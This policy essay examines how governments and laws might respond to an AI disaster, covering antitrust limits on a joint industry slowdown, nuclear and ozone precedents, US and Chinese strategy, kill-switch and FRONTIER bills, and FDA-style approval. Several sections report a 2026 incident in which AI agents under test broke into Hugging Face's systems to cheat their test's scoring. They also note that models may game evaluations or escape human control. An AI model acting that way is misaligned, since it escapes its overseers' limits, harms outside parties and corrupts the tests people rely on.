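Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share research and information about threats. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the forum does not inspect its members or rate their safety.

AI companies have a weaker incentive to police one another than utilities had. A household in Pennsylvania could not punish Metropolitan Edison by buying nuclear power from a better utility, while an unhappy OpenAI customer can switch to Anthropic or Google in an afternoon. California has also sued only OpenAI. As long as blame falls on a single company, its rivals may gain from its accident. The incentive would be much stronger if an accident led to a rule or loss of trust that affected every AI company.

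AI companies that agreed to slow down would also have to avoid breaking competition law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down alone.

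The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies acting alike is not enough to show an agreement, because each may have its own reasons. Four executives praising the same idea in public does not clearly show a deal. But if they did make one, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled against the society, refusing to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

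Inspections like the nuclear industry's should be legally safer than a joint slowdown, because the utilities never used them to agree on how many reactors to build. The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But a company that does so loses ground to its rivals, and a joint slowdown, which would hurt each company much less, might be illegal.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", so his administration is unlikely to give companies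 permission to slow down together any time soon.

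## What governments want from AI

President Trump's reluctance to slow AI companies down fits a wider claim that disasters slow a technology the state can do without and speed up one it thinks it needs. Utilities could burn coal after Three Mile Island, but after September 11 officials saw no substitute for more surveillance. The claim can easily become true by definition, because anyone can say that a government must have needed whatever technology it kept after a disaster. A fair test requires evidence of the need that predates the disaster, or a technology with both civilian and strategic uses, so that one disaster can affect each use differently.

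### Reactors for warships, weapons and France

In 1979 the United States had reactors in warships as well as power plants, and the navy kept building nuclear-powered submarines after the accident at Three Mile Island that year. It commissioned the first of 18 Ohio-class missile submarines in 1981, and by 1996 it had a total of 62 Los Angeles-class attack submarines. The navy had no good substitute, because a diesel submarine has to take in air regularly to run its engines. The accident improved the standing of the naval reactor programme. Congress asked its head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, how his crews avoided such accidents, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations chose a retired submarine officer as its first president.

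This comparison supports the claim, but the two kinds of reactor differed in more than their importance to the state. Naval reactors had a good safety record, taxpayers paid for them, and the navy did not need an NRC licence. The loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963 is a harder test because the disaster struck the navy itself. All 129 people on board died, probably after a pipe failed. The navy introduced much stricter checks on hulls and piping and kept building nuclear submarines.

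The United States also kept its nuclear weapons after the reactor accidents. Its stockpile stayed above 22,000 warheads throughout the 1980s, while the government replaced older types with newer ones. But Chernobyl contributed to the closure of the N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, which helped make plutonium for those warheads. The N Reactor used graphite, as the Chernobyl reactor did, and lacked a full containment building. The Department of Energy shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it. By then the country had more plutonium than it needed, as the energy secretary told Congress a year later.

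The government still wanted nuclear weapons, but it could do without another year's plutonium. A government that depends on AI might similarly accept a pause in training new models if its existing ones were good enough, though it would be much less willing if it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

Long before Chernobyl, France had decided it needed nuclear power. It had little oil or gas, and after the oil embargo of 1973 its government ordered many reactors. After Chernobyl, the state-owned utility finished about twenty more, including two it began after the accident, and then started no others until 2007. France's need for energy seems to have kept the programme going after the accident, and the programme ended because the country had a surplus of electricity. French officials had also played down the fallout, so the public may have put less pressure on them than Germans put on their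 government.

The nuclear cases support only half of the claim. A state's need for a technology often protected it after an accident, though not in Germany, which continued its nuclear phase-out even when gas was scarce in 2022. But no accident in these cases made the technology grow faster. Technologies grew faster when they seemed to be the remedy for a crisis. France built reactors faster because of an oil shortage, and the United States expanded surveillance because of an attack that better intelligence might have stopped. So the effect of an AI disaster would depend partly on whether officials saw AI as its cause or as a way to prevent the next one.

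### American aims

The US government declared its need for AI well before any serious AI disaster. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology. In his preface, Trump calls such dominance a "national security imperative", according to Computer Weekly. The plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, according to excerpts in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the defence think tank CNAS.

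Military use has since grown quickly. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. In June Trump signed a memorandum ordering military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to take the most advanced models from several suppliers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, the aim is "technological overmatch against every adversary", and the systems must be robust and controllable.

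The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind, but it could matter a great deal after an accident. If a company discovered a dangerous fault in a model, it might have to keep the military's copy running until officials agreed to a shutdown.

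The Trump administration's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, is the clearest evidence of how it weighs danger against need. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and security on May 21, 2026, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order he signed on June 2 as an attempt to strengthen cyber defences after models like Mythos exposed serious weaknesses.

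The order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). An earlier draft asked for 90 days (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). Companies can refuse, and a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that nothing in the order authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. Most of the order's other provisions increase the use of AI. They include helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools, looking for money to pay for them, and setting up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws.

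The administration kept to voluntary measures after the break-in at Hugging Face. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the controls should ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Hugging Face incident probably influenced this wording, which closely describes it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them on the same day.

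### Chinese and European aims

China's government also wants more AI but is more willing to regulate it. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China still has no national law devoted to AI (Caixin, 2026). Wang also promised transition periods to reduce companies' costs and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under lighter rules. Developers would have to disclose risks and incidents, and the state would keep encouraging open development, according to the Phoenix AI research institute (2026).

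Wang used the year's accidents to argue for cooperation and, less openly, to promote Chinese AI. Wang said a Chinese model had recently helped with the response to an international security incident, with good results (Sina Finance, 2026). The model was probably GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in. China can therefore gain customers and influence from an American accident.

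On November 16, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It also describes automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026.

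The same essay calls AI a strategic technology and supports giving companies room to experiment. It recommends faster development of tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and identify faked media. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, considers its language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet, although some readers think the essay reflects the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

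The essay does not bind the government, but it is good evidence that alarm and strategic interest can coexist. It also has a diplomatic purpose, since it criticises export controls and countries that form exclusive clubs, plainly meaning the United States. But China could have made those complaints without mentioning human extinction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic.

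The European Union has put regulation first, but it now worries about falling behind. Zhou Li (2026), a Chinese commentator, reports that only 13% of European companies use AI. He describes a €20 billion fund for large computing centres and an effort to depend less on any single American supplier, partly by using Chinese open-weight models. Europe therefore needs a supply of AI that foreigners can't cut off. Although the EU is the most active regulator, its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

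Official statements are an imperfect guide to what governments want, because officials write them for an audience and keep many military plans secret. Judging by these statements, all three governments want more AI, and none is asking for a general halt. They disagree more about how closely to supervise the companies that make it.

### An accident at a lab and an attack from abroad

Suppose AI agents being tested at an American lab escape and disable the records of several hundred hospitals, and some patients die. Or suppose a foreign group uses AI to do the same damage on purpose. The entries in the table are forecasts based on how people responded to earlier accidents and attacks.

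| | Accident at an American lab | Attack by a foreign group |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the public would blame | The company, its executives and the officials who trusted them | The attackers, any government behind them and the agencies that failed to stop them |
| What regulators and prosecutors would want | Inspections, compulsory reports of incidents, and penalties | Records of who uses powerful models, and limits on those that attackers can obtain |
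| What security agencies would want | Tighter security at labs and earlier access to their models | Better defensive AI, more surveillance and the means to strike back |
| Probable effect on AI development | Slower at that company and perhaps at all of them | Faster for the state's own uses |

The case for restraint is most likely to succeed after an accident at a lab, because the lab responsible is domestic and well known. After the Hugging Face incident, California sued OpenAI, while the federal government asked for voluntary controls. Deaths in hospitals would make voluntary controls much harder to defend, particularly if the lab had signed the accord. Congress might then demand inspections regardless of what the president preferred.

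But the military would still want AI models. It could punish the company responsible and buy from another, as it did when it moved work away from Anthropic. An accident could even bring the state and the labs closer, because officials who no longer trusted a company might ask for permanent staff inside it or a say in what it trained. Zhou reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. A government that held those shares would lose money if it stopped the companies' work.

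Rivalry with China could motivate the American government to prevent AI accidents, but it could also discourage a slowdown after one. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued in 2025 that one large accident might stall American AI, as nuclear accidents had stalled reactors, and let China leap ahead. To make such an accident less likely, it recommended that the government employ more experts and keep a central record of AI incidents. That is sensible advice, but the forecast assumes that politicians would accept falling behind. If they already believe that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, they have a strong reason to resist one. The article also relies on a statistical estimate that Three Mile Island cut reactor construction worldwide by 72%, whereas Csereklyei found no measurable worldwide effect.

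China's reaction to the Hugging Face incident suggests that it would not stop developing AI just because another country did. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website in July 2026 compared OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It blamed the incident on the American preference for letting the market lead, and rejected the idea of stopping AI development.

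A foreign attack would direct public anger outward, much as September 11 did. Its effect on AI companies would depend on which model the attackers used. If they used an American company's hosted model, the company would share the blame, and Congress might require it to verify its customers' identities. If they used a Chinese open-weight model, American politicians would probably try to ban such models and subsidise domestic ones. Neither response would reduce the government's own demand for AI.

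### More AI as the defence against AI

The argument for answering misuse with more AI is strongest in computer security. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help a thief or the hospital, and the hospital is safe from any flaw it finds and fixes first. A country that stopped improving its models would leave its defenders with older tools while foreign attackers obtained newer ones. A careful official with no financial ties to AI companies could find this argument persuasive.

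The same argument could be made after much worse disasters. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better model for pandemic defence.

Defending against a danger takes much more than finding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI finds 1,000 serious software flaws a month and engineers can repair 300 of them. A better model that finds 2,000 wouldn't make hospitals any safer unless it also sped up repairs. Many hospitals and water utilities run old equipment that they can't easily switch off to update. A new pathogen is an even harder problem. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of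 patients while the disease spread.

Defensive needs also don't justify every kind of AI. A bank can defend itself with an existing model, so its needs are a weak argument for training one that nobody yet knows how to control. If the danger came from training such a model, as in the accident at a lab, building a more powerful one in response could make matters worse. The biodefence programme that followed the anthrax letters had a similar weakness, since it gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens.

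Governments might therefore restrict public access to the strongest models while expanding their own use of them. The June order already moves in this direction by offering early access to "trusted partners" who protect important systems. Under such a policy, AI spending could rise even as ordinary customers and small companies found the best models harder to get. This would redirect AI by changing who uses it, and perhaps who develops it, without necessarily slowing it down.

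### A danger to the leaders themselves

Some people who fear human extinction from AI think all these precedents are misleading. Politicians could wait for a reactor disaster or a drug-testing failure because their own lives were not at stake. Many may have preferred to do nothing until the public forced them to act. An AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone, including presidents and generals, and there might be no smaller disaster beforehand. Once leaders understood this, they would take the danger as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

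Governments want AI because it promises them power, but a system no one controls would give them none. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would share this reason to avoid such a system, so each could believe that the other feared it without trusting the other's goodwill. If this is right, a strong strategic interest in AI could become a reason for restraint. The argument doesn't require leaders to be unselfish or the public to be well informed.

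Nuclear weapons are the best precedent, because governments recognised the danger before anyone had exploded one. Their first response was still to build them. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might develop a nuclear bomb, which helped to start the American programme. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up theirs, and the Soviets wanted a ban first. In 1949 the US government's scientific advisers recommended against rushing to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Harry Truman went ahead because the Soviet Union might build one too.

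The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and fear for their own survival persuaded their leaders to limit how they tested and handled nuclear weapons. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. But they kept testing underground and making more weapons, and the number of warheads in the world had more than doubled by 1986.

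A fictional disaster may also have influenced President Ronald Reagan. In 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Two years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. The film was at most a small cause, because Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Still, these events show that leaders can reach an agreement without first living through the disaster they fear. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in 1986.

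Pandemics are weaker evidence. COVID-19 put Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital, yet neither country made preparing for the next pandemic a lasting priority. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. The comparison with AI is imperfect because leaders get the best available treatment for a disease and most expect to survive. But Johnson and Trump experienced the danger of a pandemic far more directly than any leader is likely to experience the danger of an AI that threatens humanity.

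Biological weapons are a more encouraging case, because governments agreed to ban them without an attack forcing them to act. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. But Nixon's advisers thought they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so he gave up little by renouncing them. The Soviet Union still saw an advantage in biological weapons, despite the danger they posed to everyone, and secretly built an enormous programme after signing the treaty.

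The argument about leaders' survival is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because an AI that escaped control could threaten its owner first. A government can own a nuclear weapon for decades without being harmed by it, and may feel safer for having it. It would be much less eager to build a bomb that might explode in storage, which is a closer comparison to AI.

Even a leader who fears AI would gain little by stopping alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have a 5% chance of losing control of an AI system that would then kill everyone. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is about 9.8%. If one country stops, the risk falls only to 5%, and its rival gets the whole advantage if the technology works. If both stop, the risk disappears. Leaders who believe in the danger therefore have much more reason to seek an agreement than to pause alone, and each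 would need a way to check that the other was complying.

The United States and China showed signs of interest in such an agreement in November 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, and Bessent said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The two governments had already agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. These steps resemble the 1963 hotline more than the 1987 missile treaty, because they could help prevent a misunderstanding but don't require either country to build less.

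## Which rules and institutions are ready for an AI disaster

Governments usually respond to a disaster with laws and proposals that already exist. Congress already had Kefauver's drug bill when the thalidomide story broke, Germany had its 2002 nuclear exit law before Fukushima, and the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on the subjects of both Chernobyl treaties. The laws, agencies and drafts that exist in late 2026 are therefore a good guide to what governments would use after an AI disaster, and there are many more of them than two years earlier. But the only known time the American government forced a company to withdraw frontier models, it used an export law.

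### Warning shots and treaties

The Option Space examines when warning shots, meaning any events that make an extreme future danger seem real, lead to international agreements. A warning shot can be a scientific discovery as well as an accident. The paper's main cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, damage to the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concludes that an agreement is more likely if five conditions already hold. The table applies these conditions to two of the cases and, as a rough judgement, to AI in late 2026.

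| Condition | Ozone layer | COVID-19 | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization | None with both experts and diplomatic standing |
| A clear cause | Strong theory, with proof soon afterwards | Disputed origin | Depends largely on companies' records |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Likely for software or a pathogen |
| Political alignment | Yes, after the US and industry came round | Weak | Weak |
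| Available solutions | Framework treaty, substitutes in development | Vaccines, but no agreement on sharing them | Several drafts, mostly untested |

The ozone layer is the most encouraging case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against limits for the next decade, with considerable success. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that committed them to research and further talks but not to cuts. In May, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC use by 1999. They later tightened it and added a fund for poorer countries, and the world has now phased out 98% of ozone-depleting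 substances relative to 1990 levels.

The case doesn't fit all five conditions neatly. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, so the negotiators relied on the older theory. DuPont, the largest producer, had publicly backed international limits in 1986. The Option Space attributes this to its profitable substitutes, but these were years from large-scale sale and cost more than CFCs, so DuPont also needed limits to create a market for them. No AI company is clearly in that position, which would require a safer but more expensive kind of model that customers would buy only if the law ruled out the alternatives.

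Disease outbreaks produced weaker agreements. SARS led governments to strengthen existing health regulations in 2005, but the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to no binding agreement. A pandemic treaty followed COVID-19, but it took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States.

The Option Space calls its list a rough map and warns that the conditions overlap and depend on political chance. Its cases are ones that people often cite in discussions of AI. With five overlapping conditions and so few cases, anyone could explain almost any outcome afterwards. Fukushima is a useful check because the IAEA already existed, nobody doubted the cause, and the accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan. Most of the damage stayed inside Japan, which fits the condition about borders. But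 governments also already had the Chernobyl treaties and may have seen less need for new ones.

### The laws in force

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of existing AI laws because it was a real loss of control that did little direct harm.

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of them. Makers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of serious harm and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and ten days if somebody dies. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission could demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask its maker to restrict or withdraw it, and could fine a maker that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A withdrawal within a week is unlikely,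 since the Commission would probably want to examine the model and talk to its maker first. The Act also excludes models still in research and development, so it might not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Victims would get little special help, because the EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. It also counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in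 as a loss of control. California's suit against OpenAI relies instead on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which are much older. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it takes effect only in January 2027.

Congress has passed no comparable federal law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal them.

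The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests frontier models, but neither can compel a company to submit one. The American institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Trump's June order added classified benchmarks that the NSA administers (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but a month later the White House still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

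After a disaster, staff at government AI security institutes would be among the officials best able to understand a faulty model, but they would have to ask its maker for access. The institutes may also have trouble helping each other. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. If the United States hesitates to share models with Britain, it will probably share even less with China.

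### An export rule as an off switch

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the danger. It believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but argued that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

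Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The department lifted the controls on June 30, as Anthropic announced in a message that Willison (2026) quotes.

The US government can therefore stop a hosted model within hours. But the order was about who could use the models, and it shut them down only because Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality. A company that could check nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. The order would also have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself.

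The Cato Institute calls voluntary tests combined with export controls "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but thinks the FDA at least has to give technical reasons and follow a process that companies can contest, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set in law by Congress. Although Cato distrusts regulators and Anthropic wants to be regulated on predictable terms, both think Congress should act.

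### The bills in Congress

Several draft laws would give the government a clearer power to stop a model. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their models. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, inspect it and issue subpoenas. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help investigators trace the cause. It could ask for the order to be reconsidered, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

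The FRONTIER Act goes further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need a yearly independent audit. The largest would also have to give a licensed private assessor access to their unredacted records at any time. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

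An expiry date alone does little to ensure that an order ends. After September 11, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the collection of telephone records and renewed the orders every 30 to 45 days for more than four years. The FRONTIER Act protects better against repeated renewal, because Congress would receive each order and the company could challenge it in court.

The fines may be too small to deter companies. The Kill Switch Act's maximum for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $600 million a month, about a tenth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers each month. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is half that, but it would make wilful defiance a crime, which executives are more likely to fear than a fine.

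The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Its summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois among those it targets. The Act would leave in place laws that apply to businesses generally, so suits like California's could probably continue. An earlier bipartisan draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours.

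In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. It would also override state laws. They had published no text by mid-September, according to a summary of a Reuters report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

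| Rule or body | Status | What officials could do in the first week | Would it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Demand documents and begin an evaluation | Doubtful, because the main model was unreleased |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Receive a report | Doubtful, because nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Nothing yet | No |
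| US and British institutes | Voluntary | Test a model if its maker agrees | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | Cut off foreign users | Hardly, because OpenAI was running the agents itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Order a shutdown, demand records, investigate | Doubtful, because of an exception for testing |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Suspend a model | Probably for reporting, less clearly for suspension |

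### An FDA for AI

Most of these powers apply once something has gone wrong. Approval regulation would stop a dangerous model earlier, and after a disaster many people would probably ask for an FDA for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell explain that approval regulation combines the power to require tests before a product can go further with the power to decide, based on the results, whether the company may proceed. Companies test carefully because they need the regulator's permission. Even a company with profitable drugs already on sale has to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its future profits depend on getting new drugs approved.

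Drug approval works because regulators can identify the product and its maker, know which harms to look for, and can see that the tests are happening. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but users can retrain a frontier AI model or connect it to new tools, and it may then do things nobody tested. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.

AI also has no accepted equivalent of a clinical trial. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they can estimate how often from large numbers of patients. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened. The usual substitute is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house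 prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than it does afterwards, or try to cheat the test, which a drug cannot do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to cheat the scoring of their test.

Approval before sale may also come too late for AI. A thief can copy an unreleased model, and the model can do harm while its developer is testing it, whereas an abandoned drug can stay in storage without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need permission for a large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. The Hugging Face break-in two years later made that question much more pressing.

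Enforcement is hard even for drugs. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later. AI companies share less information than drug companies, and they could move some work to countries with weaker rules. But regulators would have few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Large training runs also need data centres that are hard to hide.

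Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval rules for AI, and suggest that governments start with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with drugs. Federal drug law began in 1906 with no power to stop most medicines before sale, and Congress didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. They acknowledge that with AI, the worst harm might come before governments have learned enough.

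Supporters of approval think it would produce the missing tests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to sell them. The history of randomised trials partly supports this, although the FDA was spreading an existing method. A regulator can require a good test far more easily than it can invent one. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours approval, but recommends several steps before governments apply it to frontier models.

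Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model would hold back all its uses at once, from reading medical scans to finding software flaws. It also argues that large companies would cope with the rules much better than start-ups. The American drug law did favor large companies in this way, though few small companies train frontier models. The harm from delay is the stronger objection, particularly if defenders need a new model as urgently as attackers want one.

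Some proposals already contain parts of an approval system. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would make the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Another plan, reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology, would make CAISI's tests compulsory but would not let CAISI block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, a weakness similar to one in American drug law until 1962.

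### A ready answer to a different problem

A rule that is ready when a disaster happens may not address that disaster. Thalidomide was a safety disaster, but it helped pass a rule requiring drugs to be effective. The AI Kill Switch Act could prove a similar mismatch. Its draft is dated July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed a break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for it (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The bill's sponsors then cited the break-in as a reason to pass it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

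But the draft covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the break-in might not have justified a shutdown order. The exception makes sense for ordinary tests, in which developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but the drafters seem not to have allowed for agents escaping a test. A government lawyer could reply that the damage happened on another company's computers, well outside any test. Officials might still hesitate to shut down a major company's model when their legal authority is in doubt.

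The Senate talks could produce another mismatch. Cruz has described them as dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If Congress passed the resulting bill after a cyberattack, the government might test mainly for those threats rather than for cyberattack risks.

A disaster can also help pass provisions that companies already wanted, such as an end to separate state rules. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write some of its most important regulations. If Congress cancelled the state rules immediately, companies could face fewer obligations during those 180 days than they had before the disaster.

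Existing rules could be least suited to a disaster involving an open-weight model. A government can order a company to shut down a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If attackers used such a model, a government under pressure to act might restrict hosted models, whose makers had done nothing wrong, while the attackers' copies kept running. Cutting off public money, the approach taken with risky pathogen research, would not help either.

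Congress could reduce this risk by preparing powers to preserve records, question staff and briefly suspend a model, which would be useful whatever the cause. Permanent rules could then wait until investigators knew what had gone wrong. The commission on Three Mile Island took about seven months to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final one would last four and a half months in total, so a suspension would expire before an inquiry that long had finished unless the commerce secretary could justify renewing it.
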